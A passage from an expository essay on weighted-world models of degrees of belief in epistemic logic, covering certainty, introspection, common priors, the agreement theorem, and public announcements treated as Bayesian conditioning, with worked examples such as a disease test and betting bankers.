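Now suppose she is certain of p and certain that p implies q. At any accessible world where q is false, either p is false or the implication is false. The negations of p and of the implication both have degree 0, so not-q also has degree 0, and she is certain of q.

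Introspection holds because all the worlds in a cell have the same accessible worlds with the same weights, so the agent's degree of belief in p is the same at all of them. If that degree is 1, then "the degree of p is 1" is true throughout the cell, and she is certain of it. If it is below 1, she is likewise certain that it is below 1. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber derive both introspection principles from the single axiom that an agent gives probability 1 to every true statement about her own probabilities.

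The argument for truth also shows that no true proposition has degree 0 in this design. An example from van Eijck and Renne's *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) shows how this limits what the models can represent. Three horses run a race, and the agent gives weights 3, 2 and 1 to the worlds where horses 1, 2 and 3 win, respectively. To make her certain that horse 3 will not win, van Eijck and Renne keep the weight of the world where it wins but cut the link to that world. If horse 1 is going to win, only the first two worlds are then accessible, and her degrees of belief that horses 1, 2 and 3 will win are 3/5, 2/5 and 0.

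But the third world is still in the model, in a cell of its own, so if horse 3 is going to win, the agent is certain that it will. The model fits someone who has found out whether horse 3 will win, not someone who has dismissed horse 3 and may be wrong.

### Zero weight as inaccessibility

The alternative is to drop the accessibility relation and let zero weight exclude a world. What Zoe leaves open depends on which world is actual, so a single list of weights is not enough for her original situation. Each world needs its own:

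| Situation | Weight of w1 | Weight of w2 | Weight of w3 | Weight of w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radio, w1 or w2 actual | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No radio, w3 or w4 actual | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Radio playing, any world actual | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The degree of belief in p at a world is now the weight that world's list gives to p, divided by the list's total weight. We can recover accessibility by counting v as accessible from w exactly when w's list gives v a positive weight. Under this rule, the first two rows yield Zoe's original cells.

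Halpern calls this recovered relation the support relation and proves that an agent is certain of exactly the claims that are true at all the worlds accessible under it. This holds because a degree of belief falls below 1 only if the claim is false at some world with positive weight. The support relation is always serial, because the weights are divided by their total and so cannot all be zero. The modeller can choose whether to impose other conditions on the relation, and each has the same effect on certainty as it had on knowledge.

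With the radio playing, Zoe's weights are the same whichever world is actual: 1 for w1, 3 for w2 and 0 for the others. If the actual world is w4, the empty yard, her degree of belief in a hen is 4/4, so she is certain that there is a hen when there isn't one. Her degree of belief in a dog is 1/4, as it would be if she were hearing a real hen.

When an agent assigns the same weights at every world, as here, Halpern shows that she can be certain of something false only at worlds with zero weight. If she is certain of p, every world where p is false has zero weight. She therefore gives probability 0 to the proposition that at least one of her certainties is false. For Zoe, this proposition is {w3, w4}. She is certain that everything she is certain of is true, and when the yard is empty, this certainty is also false.

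A logic without probabilities shows a similar pattern. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) uses whole numbers to grade worlds by plausibility, and treats some worlds as implausible altogether. Its strongest operator behaves like S5 knowledge at plausible worlds, but at implausible ones an agent can "know" something false. The paper calls this somewhat undesirable. It is a defect if the operator is meant to represent knowledge, but a belief operator has to allow false beliefs, as the radio example shows.

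An agent can be certain of something false even when every world has positive weight. Suppose the four worlds again have weights 1, 3, 4 and 2, and take Zoe's accessibility relation for belief with the radio playing, which leads from every world to w1 and w2. At w4, her degree of belief in a hen is again 4/4, although w4 has positive weight. The ratio is defined for any relation that makes at least one world accessible from each world, as long as the total weight is finite. In van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's models, the agent avoids false certainty because the actual world is always accessible.

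Van Eijck and Renne ban worlds with zero probability, which they describe as a personal preference. The philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen allowed such worlds in his logic of conviction, in which people can be convinced of something false. Van Eijck and Renne say that adapting either system to the other's choice is trivial. This is true mathematically, but the choice determines whether an agent can be certain and mistaken, so it should depend on whether certainty is meant to represent knowledge or a very strong belief.

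### Certainty about one's own degrees of belief

"Zoe's degree of belief in a dog is 1/4" is itself a proposition. Without the radio, it is true at w1 and w2. Those are the only worlds open to her at w2, so at w2 she is certain that her degree of belief is 1/4.

In general, an agent is certain of all her degrees of belief if the same worlds are open to her at every open world as at the actual world, with weights in the same ratios, because every proposition then has its actual degree at every open world. The condition is also necessary when the open worlds are those with positive weight. If it fails at some open world v, at least one world u has a different normalised weight at v than at the actual world. The proposition {u} then has a different degree at v, and since v has positive weight, the agent is not certain of her degree of belief in {u}.

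*A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) discusses this condition using Fagin and Halpern's name for it, the "state determined property". It requires an agent to have the same probabilities at all the worlds she considers possible.

The condition can fail because the weights differ between lists. Suppose the list for w2 still gives w1 and w2 the weights 1 and 3, but the list for w1 gives them 1 and 1. At w2, Zoe's degree of belief in a dog is 1/4, but at w1, which is open to her, it would be 1/2. Since she gives w1 a degree of 1/4, she is only 3/4 sure that her degree of belief in a dog is 1/4.

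It can also fail when the weights are fixed and the open worlds differ. Williamson's model of Mr Magoo is an example if every height has the same weight. If the tree is 100 inches tall, the heights 99, 100 and 101 are open, so Magoo's degree of belief that the tree is at most 100 inches tall is 2/3. If the tree were 99 inches tall, this degree would be 1, and if it were 101 inches tall, it would be 1/3. So he gives equal weight to three hypotheses about how strongly he believes that the tree is at most 100 inches tall.

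Halpern connects the condition with Miller's principle, which links degrees of belief to beliefs about them. For a single agent, the principle requires that if she supposes that her degree of belief in p lies between a and b, her degree of belief in p on that supposition also lies between a and b. Zoe violates this at w2 in the example with two lists. Supposing that her degree of belief in a dog is 1/2 leaves only w1, which has a dog, so her degree of belief in a dog on that supposition is 1. Halpern proves that, for given worlds and weights, the condition holds exactly when Miller's principle holds under every assignment of truth values to the basic claims.

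An agent can be uncertain about objective chances and still be certain of her own degrees of belief. In another of Halpern's examples, someone tosses a coin that is either fair or biased, and the biased coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads. Halpern uses the example to motivate models in which different worlds have different probabilities, but we can also include the type of coin in the description of the worlds. If both types are equally likely, suitable weights are 3 for "fair, heads", 3 for "fair, tails", 2 for "biased, heads" and 4 for "biased, tails". The agent's degree of belief in heads is then 5/12 at all four worlds, so she is certain of this figure even though she is unsure whether the chance of heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

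### Where the weights come from

The weights have to come from outside the model. Sometimes they come from known chances, as with the coin. In an example from *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics*, one die shows a six with probability 1/4 and another shows a three with probability 1/6, so the world where both happen gets the product, 1/24. A person's betting odds can also guide the weights. If Zoe thinks fair odds are 3 to 1 in favor of there being no dog, the worlds without a dog should together weigh three times as much as the worlds with one.

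When nothing of this kind is available, a tempting rule is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same weight. *Implementation of Model Checking for EPL* uses it to add weights to any finite model that lacks them. Someone who assumes a coin is fair because they know nothing about its bias is applying the same rule.

The problem with equal weighting is that the degrees of belief it gives depend on how finely we divide the worlds. Suppose that w1 to w4 all have weight 1. At w2, one of the two open worlds has a dog, so Zoe's degree of belief in a dog is 1/2. If we split w1 into two worlds, one with a hen and a brown dog and one with a hen and a white dog, then three worlds are open at w2. Two of them have a dog, so equal weighting gives 2/3. With ten colours it would give 10/11. Zoe's degree of belief rises only because we have described the dog in more detail, although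 she has learned nothing about the yard.

The definition of degrees of belief does not cause this problem. If the two new worlds share the old weight of w1, say half each, every sum that mattered before the split stays the same, and so does every degree. But the weights are then no longer equal, so anyone who applies the principle of indifference needs a reason to treat one division into worlds as the right one.

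Without such a reason it rules out very little. Zoe's weights of 1, 3, 4 and 2 come from equal weights on a finer division that splits w2 into three worlds, w3 into four and w4 into two. We can get any positive fractions on a finite set of worlds in the same way, by multiplying them all by a common denominator and splitting each world into as many parts as its resulting whole number.

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, study the problem for maximum entropy, a method that picks the most evenly spread probabilities compatible with the given information. With no information, it weights all worlds equally. In a language whose only basic claim is that an object is colourful, the method gives this claim probability 1/2. If the basic claims are instead that the object is red, blue and green, and "colourful" means that at least one of these claims is true,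 the object is colourful in seven of the eight possible worlds, so the probability is 7/8.

The problem remains even when we have some information. Suppose we learn that half of all birds fly. If the basic claims are "bird" and "flies", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three worlds, because every flying bird is a bird. Equal weights on these three worlds make half of the birds fly, so maximum entropy gives a probability of 2/3 that something is a bird.

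Halpern and Koller prove that if a rule's answers never depend on the representation, and the information consists only of certainties, the rule can infer essentially nothing beyond what follows by logic. Zoe could conclude from the clucking that there is a hen, but not how likely a dog is, just as in the unweighted model. Halpern and Koller conclude that the choice of language itself carries a good deal of information, and they construct rules whose answers stay the same under a limited class of changes in representation.

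Much therefore depends on how a modeller chooses the worlds. Goodman and Salow (2021) face a related difficulty in *Knowledge from Probability*, where they use probabilities to say which worlds are more normal than others. The probability of a single world depends on how finely the modeller distinguishes worlds, in ways that should make no difference to what anyone knows. So they choose a question and use, for each world, the probability of the answer that is true there. That probability stays the same if a modeller splits a world into several that give the same answer and share its weight.

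A modeller could spread the weight equally over the answers to a question instead of over worlds. If the question is whether there is a dog, the proposition that there is a dog gets 1/2, however many colours of dog the model distinguishes. But if the question is whether there is a brown dog, a white dog or no dog, that proposition gets 2/3 again.

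## Several agents and beliefs about beliefs

Two people can leave the same worlds open and still disagree about how likely each one is. In an example from van Eijck and Renne, one of three firms, a, b or c, will win a takeover bid. There is one world for each winner, and two bankers, whom we can call Iris and Jack, cannot rule any of them out. Iris weights the three worlds in the ratio 3:2:1, and Jack weights them 1:2:1.

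| Winner | Iris's weight | Iris's degree of belief | Jack's weight | Jack's degree of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| b | 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| c | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/4 |

Iris is willing to bet on firm a at even odds, and Jack is willing to bet against it at 3 to 1, staking three dollars to win one. At any odds in between, both expect to gain. If Iris stakes $1 on firm a and Jack stakes $2 against it, Iris expects to gain 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1, or 50 cents, and Jack expects to gain 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2, or 25 cents.

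Now suppose Jack finds out whether firm c will win. Iris knows that he has found out, but not what he learned. The weights stay the same, but Jack now has two cells, {a, b} and {c}. If a or b is going to win, his degrees of belief are 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. If c is going to win, he is certain of it. Iris's degrees of belief about the firms have not changed, but she is no longer certain of Jack's. She gives 5/6 to the proposition that his degree of belief in a is 1/3, and 1/6 to the proposition that it is 0.

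Van Eijck and Renne warn that Iris would now be unwise to bet, because if Jack is willing to bet against a at any odds, this suggests that c will win. For example, suppose Iris offers to stake $1 on firm a against $3 from Jack. Going by her degrees of belief about the firms alone, she expects to gain a dollar. But Jack will refuse if a or b is going to win, since he would then expect to lose 33 cents. He will accept only if c is going to win, in which case Iris loses her dollar. So making the offer costs her 1/6 of a dollar on average. The danger depends on the odds. If Jack has to stake only $1.50, he expects to gain whichever firm is going to win, so Iris learns nothing from his acceptance and still expects to gain 25 cents.

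### Nested claims

"Jack believes c to degree at most 0.2" is true at a and b and false at c, so Iris believes it to degree 5/6. Since 5/6 is less than 0.9, the claim "Iris believes to degree at least 0.9 that Jack believes c to degree at most 0.2" is false at every world. We can evaluate any nested claim this way, starting with the innermost claim.

Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, developed a formal language for such claims. Its statements about probability are linear inequalities of the form

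a₁P(φ₁) + ... + aₖP(φₖ) ≥ b,

where the coefficients and b are rational numbers and all the probabilities belong to the same agent. "p is at least twice as likely as q" becomes P(p) − 2P(q) ≥ 0. Sums also make conditional probabilities expressible without division. If q has positive probability, "the probability of p given q is at least 1/2" becomes P(p and q) − ½P(q) ≥ 0. Each φ can itself contain inequalities about other agents, so the claim about Iris and Jack is P_Iris(P_Jack(c) ≤ 0.2) ≥ 0.9. The language also includes knowledge. If an agent leaves two worlds open, and the probability of p is 1/2 at one and 1/4 at the other, she knows that it is at least 1/4.

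A claim is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When firm a is going to win, "c will not win" is not common knowledge between the bankers, because Iris does not know it. But both bankers give it a probability of at least 5/6 when a or b is going to win, though not when c is. The proposition that both give it at least 5/6 is therefore true in the same worlds as "c will not win", so in those worlds both give that proposition at least 5/6 too. The same holds at every further level.

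There are two ways to define this weaker, probabilistic kind of common knowledge. As *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* explains, Monderer and Samet require only that each level of nesting hold separately. Fagin and Halpern require everyone to assign at least the threshold probability to the claim and the previous level together. Someone might assign probability 0.9 to p and 0.9 to "everyone assigns at least 0.9 to p", but only 0.8 to both being true. These beliefs satisfy the first two levels of Monderer and Samet's definition at a threshold of 0.9 but fail Fagin and Halpern's.

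### A probability space for each agent at each world

Fagin and Halpern's models also start from worlds and an accessibility relation for each agent, and add a probability space for each agent at each world. A probability space consists of a set of worlds (the sample space), a collection of its subsets that have probabilities, and the probabilities themselves. All three can vary between agents and between worlds. The sample space need not contain every accessible world, and the probability of some subsets may be undefined.

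Weighted worlds are a special case in which the agent's sample space at w is R(w), and every subset of R(w) has a probability equal to its share of R(w)'s total weight.

Fagin and Halpern consider five conditions on the spaces. Perry summarizes their article in *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge* and lists the conditions with the matching axioms.

| Condition | Requirement | A case where it fails |
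|---|---|---|
| Consistency with knowledge | The sample space contains only accessible worlds | Zoe hears a hen, but her sample space still contains all four worlds |
| Objective probabilities | All agents have the same space at each world | Iris and Jack |
| Uniformity | The agent has the same space at every world in her sample space | Zoe's weights for w1 and w2 are 1 and 3 at w2, but 1 and 1 at w1 |
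| State-determined probabilities | The agent has the same space at every accessible world | An observer has a separate space for each value of a hidden bit |
| Measurability | Every claim has a probability | An observer has no probability for the bit |

If consistency with knowledge fails, an agent can know something without giving it probability 1. With her original weights of 1, 3, 4 and 2 on all four worlds, Zoe would give probability 4/10 to there being a hen, although she knows there is one. Objective probabilities suit cases like a fair coin tossed in front of everybody. They require the agents' sample spaces to match, as well as their weights.

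As before, an agent whose probabilities are state-determined knows what they are. Under uniformity, an agent gives probability 1 to every true statement about her own probabilities. If her probabilities are consistent with her knowledge, state-determination implies uniformity.

When accessibility sorts the worlds into cells, weighted models meet every condition except objective probabilities. Conversely, suppose that there are finitely many worlds, that each agent's accessibility relation sorts them into cells, and that the probability spaces satisfy consistency with knowledge, state-determined probabilities and measurability. We can then use each world's probability within its cell as its weight. Some weights may be zero, but the weights in each cell add up to 1.

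*A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (Wang, 2026) drops accessibility and uses only a probability measure over all the worlds, which can differ for each agent and at each world. In this model an agent can be certain of something false, as in the earlier models with a separate list of weights for each world.

### The bit and the coin

The two cases with a hidden bit come from an example of Fagin and Halpern's, which Pacuit and Sack work through in *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2009). One agent receives a bit, 0 or 1, then tosses a fair coin and looks at it. An observer watches but learns neither the bit nor the result. There are four worlds, all accessible to the observer. The coin "matches" the bit if it lands heads and the bit is 1, or tails and the bit is 0. Only the coin has known probabilities, which leaves at least three choices for the observer's probability space.

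| Observer's spaces | Heads | The bit is 1 | The coin matches the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One space with all four worlds | 1/2 | no probability | no probability |
| One space for each value of the bit | 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 1/2 |
| One space for each world | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

With a single probability space, some sets of worlds are not measurable, meaning that they have no probability. The observer has probabilities for heads and tails but not for the bit, and therefore none for a match. Fagin and Halpern assign such sets an inner measure, which is the probability of their largest measurable subset. The set "match" contains neither all the heads worlds nor all the tails worlds, so its only measurable subset is the empty set and its inner measure is 0. The inner measure of "no match" is also 0. Inner measures therefore do not add like probabilities, which would sum to 1 here because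 exactly one of the two must be true.

If each value of the bit has its own probability space, the observer knows that the probability of a match is 1/2, because a fair coin matches either bit half the time. Uniformity holds because both worlds in each space are assigned that space. The condition of state-determined probabilities fails because worlds with the other bit are accessible and have a different space.

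A weighted model has to assign some probability x to the bit being 1. If the coin is fair whatever the bit is, the probability of a match is x/2 + (1 − x)/2, which is 1/2 for every x. Splitting the space gives the same answer without choosing x. But it gives the observer no degree of belief strictly between 0 and 1 about the bit, so it is a poor model of someone who has an opinion about the bit.

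### Choosing the space by the adversary

In *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems*, Halpern summarises an account of this choice that he and Mark Tuttle published in 1989. One agent tosses a fair coin and presumably knows how it landed, while two others watch without seeing the result. One common answer is that a watcher should now give heads a probability of 1/2, because she has learned nothing new about the coin. Another is that the coin has already landed, so the probability is 0 or 1 and she does not know which.

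According to Halpern and Tuttle, the probability the watcher should assign to heads depends on whom she is playing against. If her opponent is the other watcher, who knows no more than she does, the right probability space contains both worlds, and heads has probability 1/2. If her opponent is the agent who tossed the coin, each world has its own probability space, and heads has probability 1 in one space and 0 in the other.

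The watcher can keep a degree of belief of 1/2 and still refuse to bet against someone who has seen the coin, for the same reason that Iris should be wary of Jack, so betting alone does not force us to split the space. The case for splitting is stronger when some events have no probability. Halpern's example is Michael Rabin's randomised algorithm for testing whether a number is prime. The aim is to prove that the algorithm is very likely to be right whatever number it receives, without assuming a probability that the number will be, say, 127,531. So each input has its own space, where the probabilities come only from the algorithm's coin tosses.

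Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, use the same approach for a problem about unreliable communication. Several computer processes each start with a 0 or a 1. They exchange messages for R rounds, and any message may get lost. Each process then outputs 0 or 1, and they should all agree. They must all output 0 if any process started with 0, and 1 if all started with 1 and every message arrived. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee all of this. In the randomised version, the processes can toss coins, and the goal is to keep the probability of disagreement low.

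In Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's model, a world specifies the inputs, the messages that arrive and the results of the coin tosses. An adversary chooses the inputs and which messages are lost, without seeing the coins. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum use a separate probability space for each choice the adversary can make, and they assign probabilities only to the coin tosses. The processes have knowledge but no degrees of belief.

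They analyse an algorithm by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch. One process draws a key, a random whole number from 1 to R, and includes it in its messages. Each process also tracks its "information level". It reaches level 1 when it has heard from all the others, directly or through other processes, and level 2 when it has heard that all the others have reached level 1. Higher levels work the same way. At the end, a process outputs 1 if it knows the key, knows that all the inputs are 1 and has a level at least as high as the key. Otherwise it outputs 0.

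Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that the levels measure nested knowledge. At level 1 a process knows all the inputs, at level 2 it knows that everyone knows them, and at level 3 it knows that everyone knows that everyone knows them. Two processes' levels never differ by more than one, so the processes disagree only if their levels differ and the key equals the higher one. This has probability at most 1/R, whatever the adversary does.

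Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raise the lower bound on the probability of disagreement from 1/(R + 1) to 1/R, so no algorithm can guarantee a lower probability against every adversary. Their proof uses two processes, p and q, and a chain of situations in which all inputs are 1. In the first situation no messages arrive, so p must output 0, since some other process might have started with 0. In the last situation p must output 1. At each step along the chain, either p or q cannot distinguish the new situation from the old one, so that process's probability of outputting 1 stays the same. In any situation, the probabilities for p and q can differ by at most ε, the largest permitted probability of disagreement. With a short enough chain, p's probability rises from 0 to 1 in R increases of at most ε each, so ε must be at least 1/R.

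The bound depends on how much the adversary can do. If at least one message must arrive in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove a lower bound of only a constant times 1/3ᴿ.

### Sharing one weight function

Agents who share a weight function can have different degrees of belief if they have different information. Suppose Zoe's neighbour Max shares her weights of 1, 3, 4 and 2. He can see whether there is a dog, but he can neither see nor hear the hen. His cells are {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}. If there is a hen and no dog, Zoe is certain that there is a hen, and Max believes it to degree 3/5. Zoe does not know Max's degree of belief. She gives probability 3/4 to its being 3/5 and 1/4 to its being 1/5, which it would be if there were a dog.

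A weight function that all the agents share is a common prior. In economics the term usually also implies that the total weight is finite, so the weights determine probabilities for someone with no information. The common prior in *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) is a probability measure over all the ways a computer system might run. Each agent's degrees of belief come from conditioning this measure on the agent's local information.

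Assuming a common prior for people is more controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge*, the economist John Harsanyi is the assumption's most famous defender, and Aumann calls it the Harsanyi doctrine. On this view, people's degrees of belief differ only because their information differs. Laplace, as quoted by van Eijck and Schwarzentruber, made the weaker claim that differences in information are one of the main causes of differences in opinion. Defenders of the stronger claim have to explain why people with the same information should weight the worlds the same way. They can't do this with the principle of indifference, because the weights it gives depend on how we divide up the worlds.

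Different weight functions can also produce the same degrees of belief. One of van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's examples, labelled "Agents with different priors", has four worlds. One agent knows whether p is true, and the other knows whether q is true. The first gives every world weight 1/4. The second gives weight 1/3 to each world where q is true and 1/6 to each world where q is false. Within each of the second agent's cells, the two worlds have equal weight, so giving every world weight 1 leaves both agents' degrees of belief unchanged.

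One function can fit everyone on the existing worlds exactly when the weight ratios multiply to 1 along every path that returns to its starting point. Each step of a path goes between two worlds that some agent cannot tell apart, and its ratio is that agent's weight for the new world divided by their weight for the old one. If the condition holds, we can give one world weight 1 and find the others by multiplying along any path. (We can treat worlds with no path between them separately.) The bankers' weights fail this condition because going from a to b by Iris's weights multiplies by 2/3 and returning by Jack's multiplies by 1/2, which gives a product of 1/3.

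### Unravelling a model

Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber prove that one weight function shared by all agents is enough if we can add more worlds. For any world in a model where each agent has its own weight function, there is a world in another model, with one shared function, where exactly the same claims in the paper's language are true. These include nested claims about degrees of belief.

Their simplest example has two worlds, w, where p is true, and u, where it is false. Two agents, whom we can call Ann and Bob, cannot tell the worlds apart. Ann gives them equal weight, so her degree of belief in p is 1/2. Bob gives u twice the weight of w, so his is 1/3. No single weight function on these two worlds fits both agents.

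The construction "unravels" the model by replacing its worlds with copies, so that no path returns to its starting point except by retracing its steps:

1. Start with a copy of w and give it weight 1.
2. For each agent, add a copy of every other world that she cannot tell apart from w. Put these copies in her cell together with the first one.
3. Weight each new copy so that the ratios within that cell match that agent's original weights.
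4. Repeat this from each new copy, using only agents other than the one whose step led to it.

Each copy has the same basic facts as the original world. For Ann and Bob, the result is a chain that goes on forever in both directions:

Suppose Ann gives worlds w and u equal weight, while Bob gives u twice the weight of w. No single pair of positive weights fits both agents, but a chain of copies of the two worlds does, with links that alternate between Ann and Bob. In one direction from a copy of w with weight 1, Bob's link leads to a copy of u with weight 2, Ann's link leads from there to a copy of w with weight 2, and Bob's next link leads to a copy of u with weight 4. In the other direction, Ann's link leads to a copy of u with weight 1, and Bob's link leads from there to a copy of w with weight ½. The chain continues in both directions, and the weights double with each of Bob's links one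 way and halve the other way.

The starting copy is in bold, the numbers in brackets are weights, and each name marks a pair of copies that the agent cannot tell apart. A single weight function now fits both agents. The two copies in each of Ann's pairs have equal weight, so her degree of belief in p is always 1/2. In each of Bob's pairs, the copy of u has twice the weight of the copy of w, so his degree of belief is always 1/3.

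### The agreement theorem

No finite model with a single weight function can do the same for Ann and Bob. In the original model, their degrees of belief are common knowledge, so in any finite counterpart, Ann's degree of belief in p must be 1/2 and Bob's 1/3 at every world connected to the starting world by a path of accessibility steps. We can ignore all other worlds. Let T be the total weight of the connected worlds and P the weight of those where p is true.

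- Ann's cells divide up the connected worlds, and p has half the weight in each cell. Adding up the cells gives P = T/2.
- Bob's cells divide up the same worlds, and p has a third of the weight in each cell. So P = T/3.

Both equations can be true only if T is zero, but all the weights are positive.

If we replace 1/2 and 1/3 with any two numbers q and r, the same argument proves the agreement theorem from Aumann's 1976 paper. If two people have a common prior and their degrees of belief in p are common knowledge, those degrees are equal. This is because P = qT and P = rT, so q = r whenever T is positive and finite. Zoe and Max can hold different degrees of belief because these are not common knowledge. Only their weighted averages over all four worlds have to match. Zoe's degree of belief in a hen is 1 on worlds with a total weight of 4 and 0 on worlds with a total weight of 6. Max's is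 1/5 on worlds with a total weight of 5 and 3/5 on the others, which also have a total weight of 5. Both averages are 4/10.

The proof works for any number of worlds, as long as their total weight is finite. In Ann and Bob's infinite chain, the weights keep doubling in one direction, so T and P are both infinite, and the equations P = T/2 and P = T/3 do not contradict each other. Any other model with one weight function for Ann and Bob must also have infinite total weight, and therefore infinitely many worlds.

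Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber suggest that their theorem shows how to define objective, or at least intersubjective, probability in terms of subjective probabilities. A serious obstacle is that the shared function's weights have an infinite total. Someone with no information could not rule out any world in the chain, so her degree of belief in p would be infinity divided by infinity. The shared function gives Ann and Bob the right degrees of belief within their cells, but it is not a probability distribution from which both could have started. The theorem establishes that no set of claims in their language can guarantee that agents have different weight functions, though such a set may rule out a shared function with a finite total.

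Averaging also explains why the bankers' bets are incompatible with a common prior of finite total weight. Jack loses whatever Iris gains, so with a common prior their average expected gains would add up to zero. They could not then both expect to gain at every world. Before Jack learns anything, both expect to gain from the $1 and $2 stakes at all three worlds. After he learns whether c will win, the same is true of the $1 and $1.50 stakes, although his degree of belief in a is no longer common knowledge.

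## Learning: removing worlds and renormalising

When Jack found out whether firm c would win, his weights stayed at 1, 2 and 1, but his degrees of belief changed because his accessibility relation did. Learning a fact always works this way in weighted models. The new information excludes some worlds, and the agent divides the weight of each remaining world by the total weight of those worlds.

### Deleting worlds and cutting links

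Suppose there is a hen and no dog, so w2 is the actual world. Zoe hears clucking and considers both w1 and w2 possible. Then someone who can see the yard calls out that there is no dog, and everybody hears it. This is a public announcement, the logicians' term for a true message that openly reaches everyone. In *Conditional Belief, Knowledge and Probability*, van Eijck and Li (2017) describe two ways to represent its effect.

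One way to model an announcement is to delete every world where the announced claim is false. This removes w1 and w3, the worlds with a dog. Of the two worlds left, only w2 has a hen, so it is the only one accessible to Zoe, and she knows that there is no dog.

The other method is to keep all four worlds and cut the accessibility links between worlds that differ on the claim. Zoe's cell {w1, w2} splits into {w1} and {w2}, and {w3, w4} splits into {w3} and {w4}. At w2, only w2 is now accessible to her.

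Deleting worlds and cutting links agree wherever the announced claim is true. Where the claim is false, deletion would remove the actual world, so deletion can only represent true announcements. Cutting links represents an announcement of *whether* there is a dog, and the updated model covers both answers. This is convenient for someone about to take a test who wants to know what each result would mean.

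### Why this is conditioning

The probability of p conditional on q is the probability of "p and q" divided by the probability of q. Bayesian conditioning means adopting this as the new probability of p after learning q. Deleting worlds or cutting links has the same effect on weighted worlds, provided p is a fact about the world.

Suppose that q is true at w and that the agent learns it. By either method, the worlds open to her at w are now those in R(w) where q is true. The weights are unchanged, so her new degree of belief in p is

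L(p ∩ q ∩ R(w)) / L(q ∩ R(w)).

Dividing the top and bottom by L(R(w)) turns them into her old degrees of belief in "p and q" and in q:

new degree of p = D(p ∩ q, w) / D(q, w).

This is her old degree of belief in p conditional on q. If all weights are positive, the remaining worlds have positive total weight, because w is one of them. If q had zero weight, the ratio would be undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a different notion of conditional probability for such cases.

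For example, with no information, Zoe would believe to degree 4/10 that there is a hen and to degree 1/10 that there is both a hen and a dog. Dividing the second by the first gives 1/4, her degree of belief that there is a dog when she hears clucking. Cutting the links between worlds with a hen and worlds without one produces her two cells.

### The disease test

Van Eijck and Renne apply link-cutting to a standard problem about medical tests. A disease affects one person in 100. The test misses 10% of people who have it (false negatives) and wrongly reports it in 20% of those who don't (false positives). The task is to find the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease.

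Before the result is known, four worlds are open. The two with the disease weigh 1 in total and the two without it weigh 99. The test's error rates determine how each total is split between its two worlds.

| World | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, positive test | 1 × 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disease, negative test | 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No disease, positive test | 99 × 0.2 | 19.8 |
| No disease, negative test | 99 × 0.8 | 79.2 |

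Announcing the result cuts the links between the positive worlds and the negative ones. After a positive result, the open worlds weigh 0.9 + 19.8 = 20.7, and the patient's degree of belief that she has the disease is 0.9/20.7, or 1/23. After a negative result, it is 0.1/79.3, or 1/793. (The paper prints 1/704 because of an arithmetical slip that begins with 88 in place of 99.)

A positive result makes the disease more than four times as likely as before, but the patient is still probably healthy. Healthy people outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, so even with a fairly low false-positive rate, false positives have 22 times the weight of true positives.

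Bayes' rule also gives 1/23, since it calculates the same ratio from the prevalence and the error rates. In his single-author 2015 draft of the paper, van Eijck calls announcement and conditioning "two sides of the same coin".

The patient cannot expect the test to raise or lower her belief on average. She gives probability 0.207 to a positive result and 0.793 to a negative one, and 0.207 × 1/23 + 0.793 × 1/793 = 0.009 + 0.001, which is the 1/100 she started with. This holds for any fact and any question, because cutting links divides a fixed total weight among the possible answers.

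### Announcements that make themselves false

The proof assumed that p is true at the same worlds before and after the announcement. This holds for facts about the yard, but it can fail for claims about what Zoe knows, because an announcement changes what she knows.

Suppose there is a hen and a dog, so w1 is actual, and someone calls out, "Zoe, there is a dog and you do not know it." Zoe does not know at any of the four worlds that there is a dog, so the claim is true at the two worlds with a dog, w1 and w3. Deleting the other two worlds leaves only w1 open to her. She now knows that there is a dog, so the claim was true when spoken but became false because she heard it.

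Philosophers call such claims Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore. They seem to break the rule of conditioning, because any claim with positive probability has probability 1 conditional on itself, but Zoe's degree of belief in this one is 0 after she hears it. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2009), in *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, note that in 2003 van Benthem used announcements about knowledge to give counterexamples to the form of Bayes' law that holds for facts.

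These cases don't show that Zoe should distribute her weights differently. She still keeps the worlds where the announcement was true when the speaker made it, with their old weights. But the sentence "there is a dog and Zoe does not know it" is no longer true at those worlds. A more careful rule takes this into account:

**The new degree of p is the old degree, conditional on the announcement, of "p will be true after the announcement".**

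If p is a fact about the yard, "p will be true after the announcement" is true at the same worlds as p, among those where the announcement can be made, so the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. The Moore sentence will be false after the announcement at both w1 and w3, so the rule correctly gives it degree 0. Van Eijck and Li prove a rule of the same form for conditional belief without numerical degrees.

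If Zoe learns two facts, she ends up with the worlds where both are true, whichever she learns first. But order can matter for announcements about what she knows. Once someone has told her that there is a dog, nobody can truthfully tell her that there is a dog and she does not know it.

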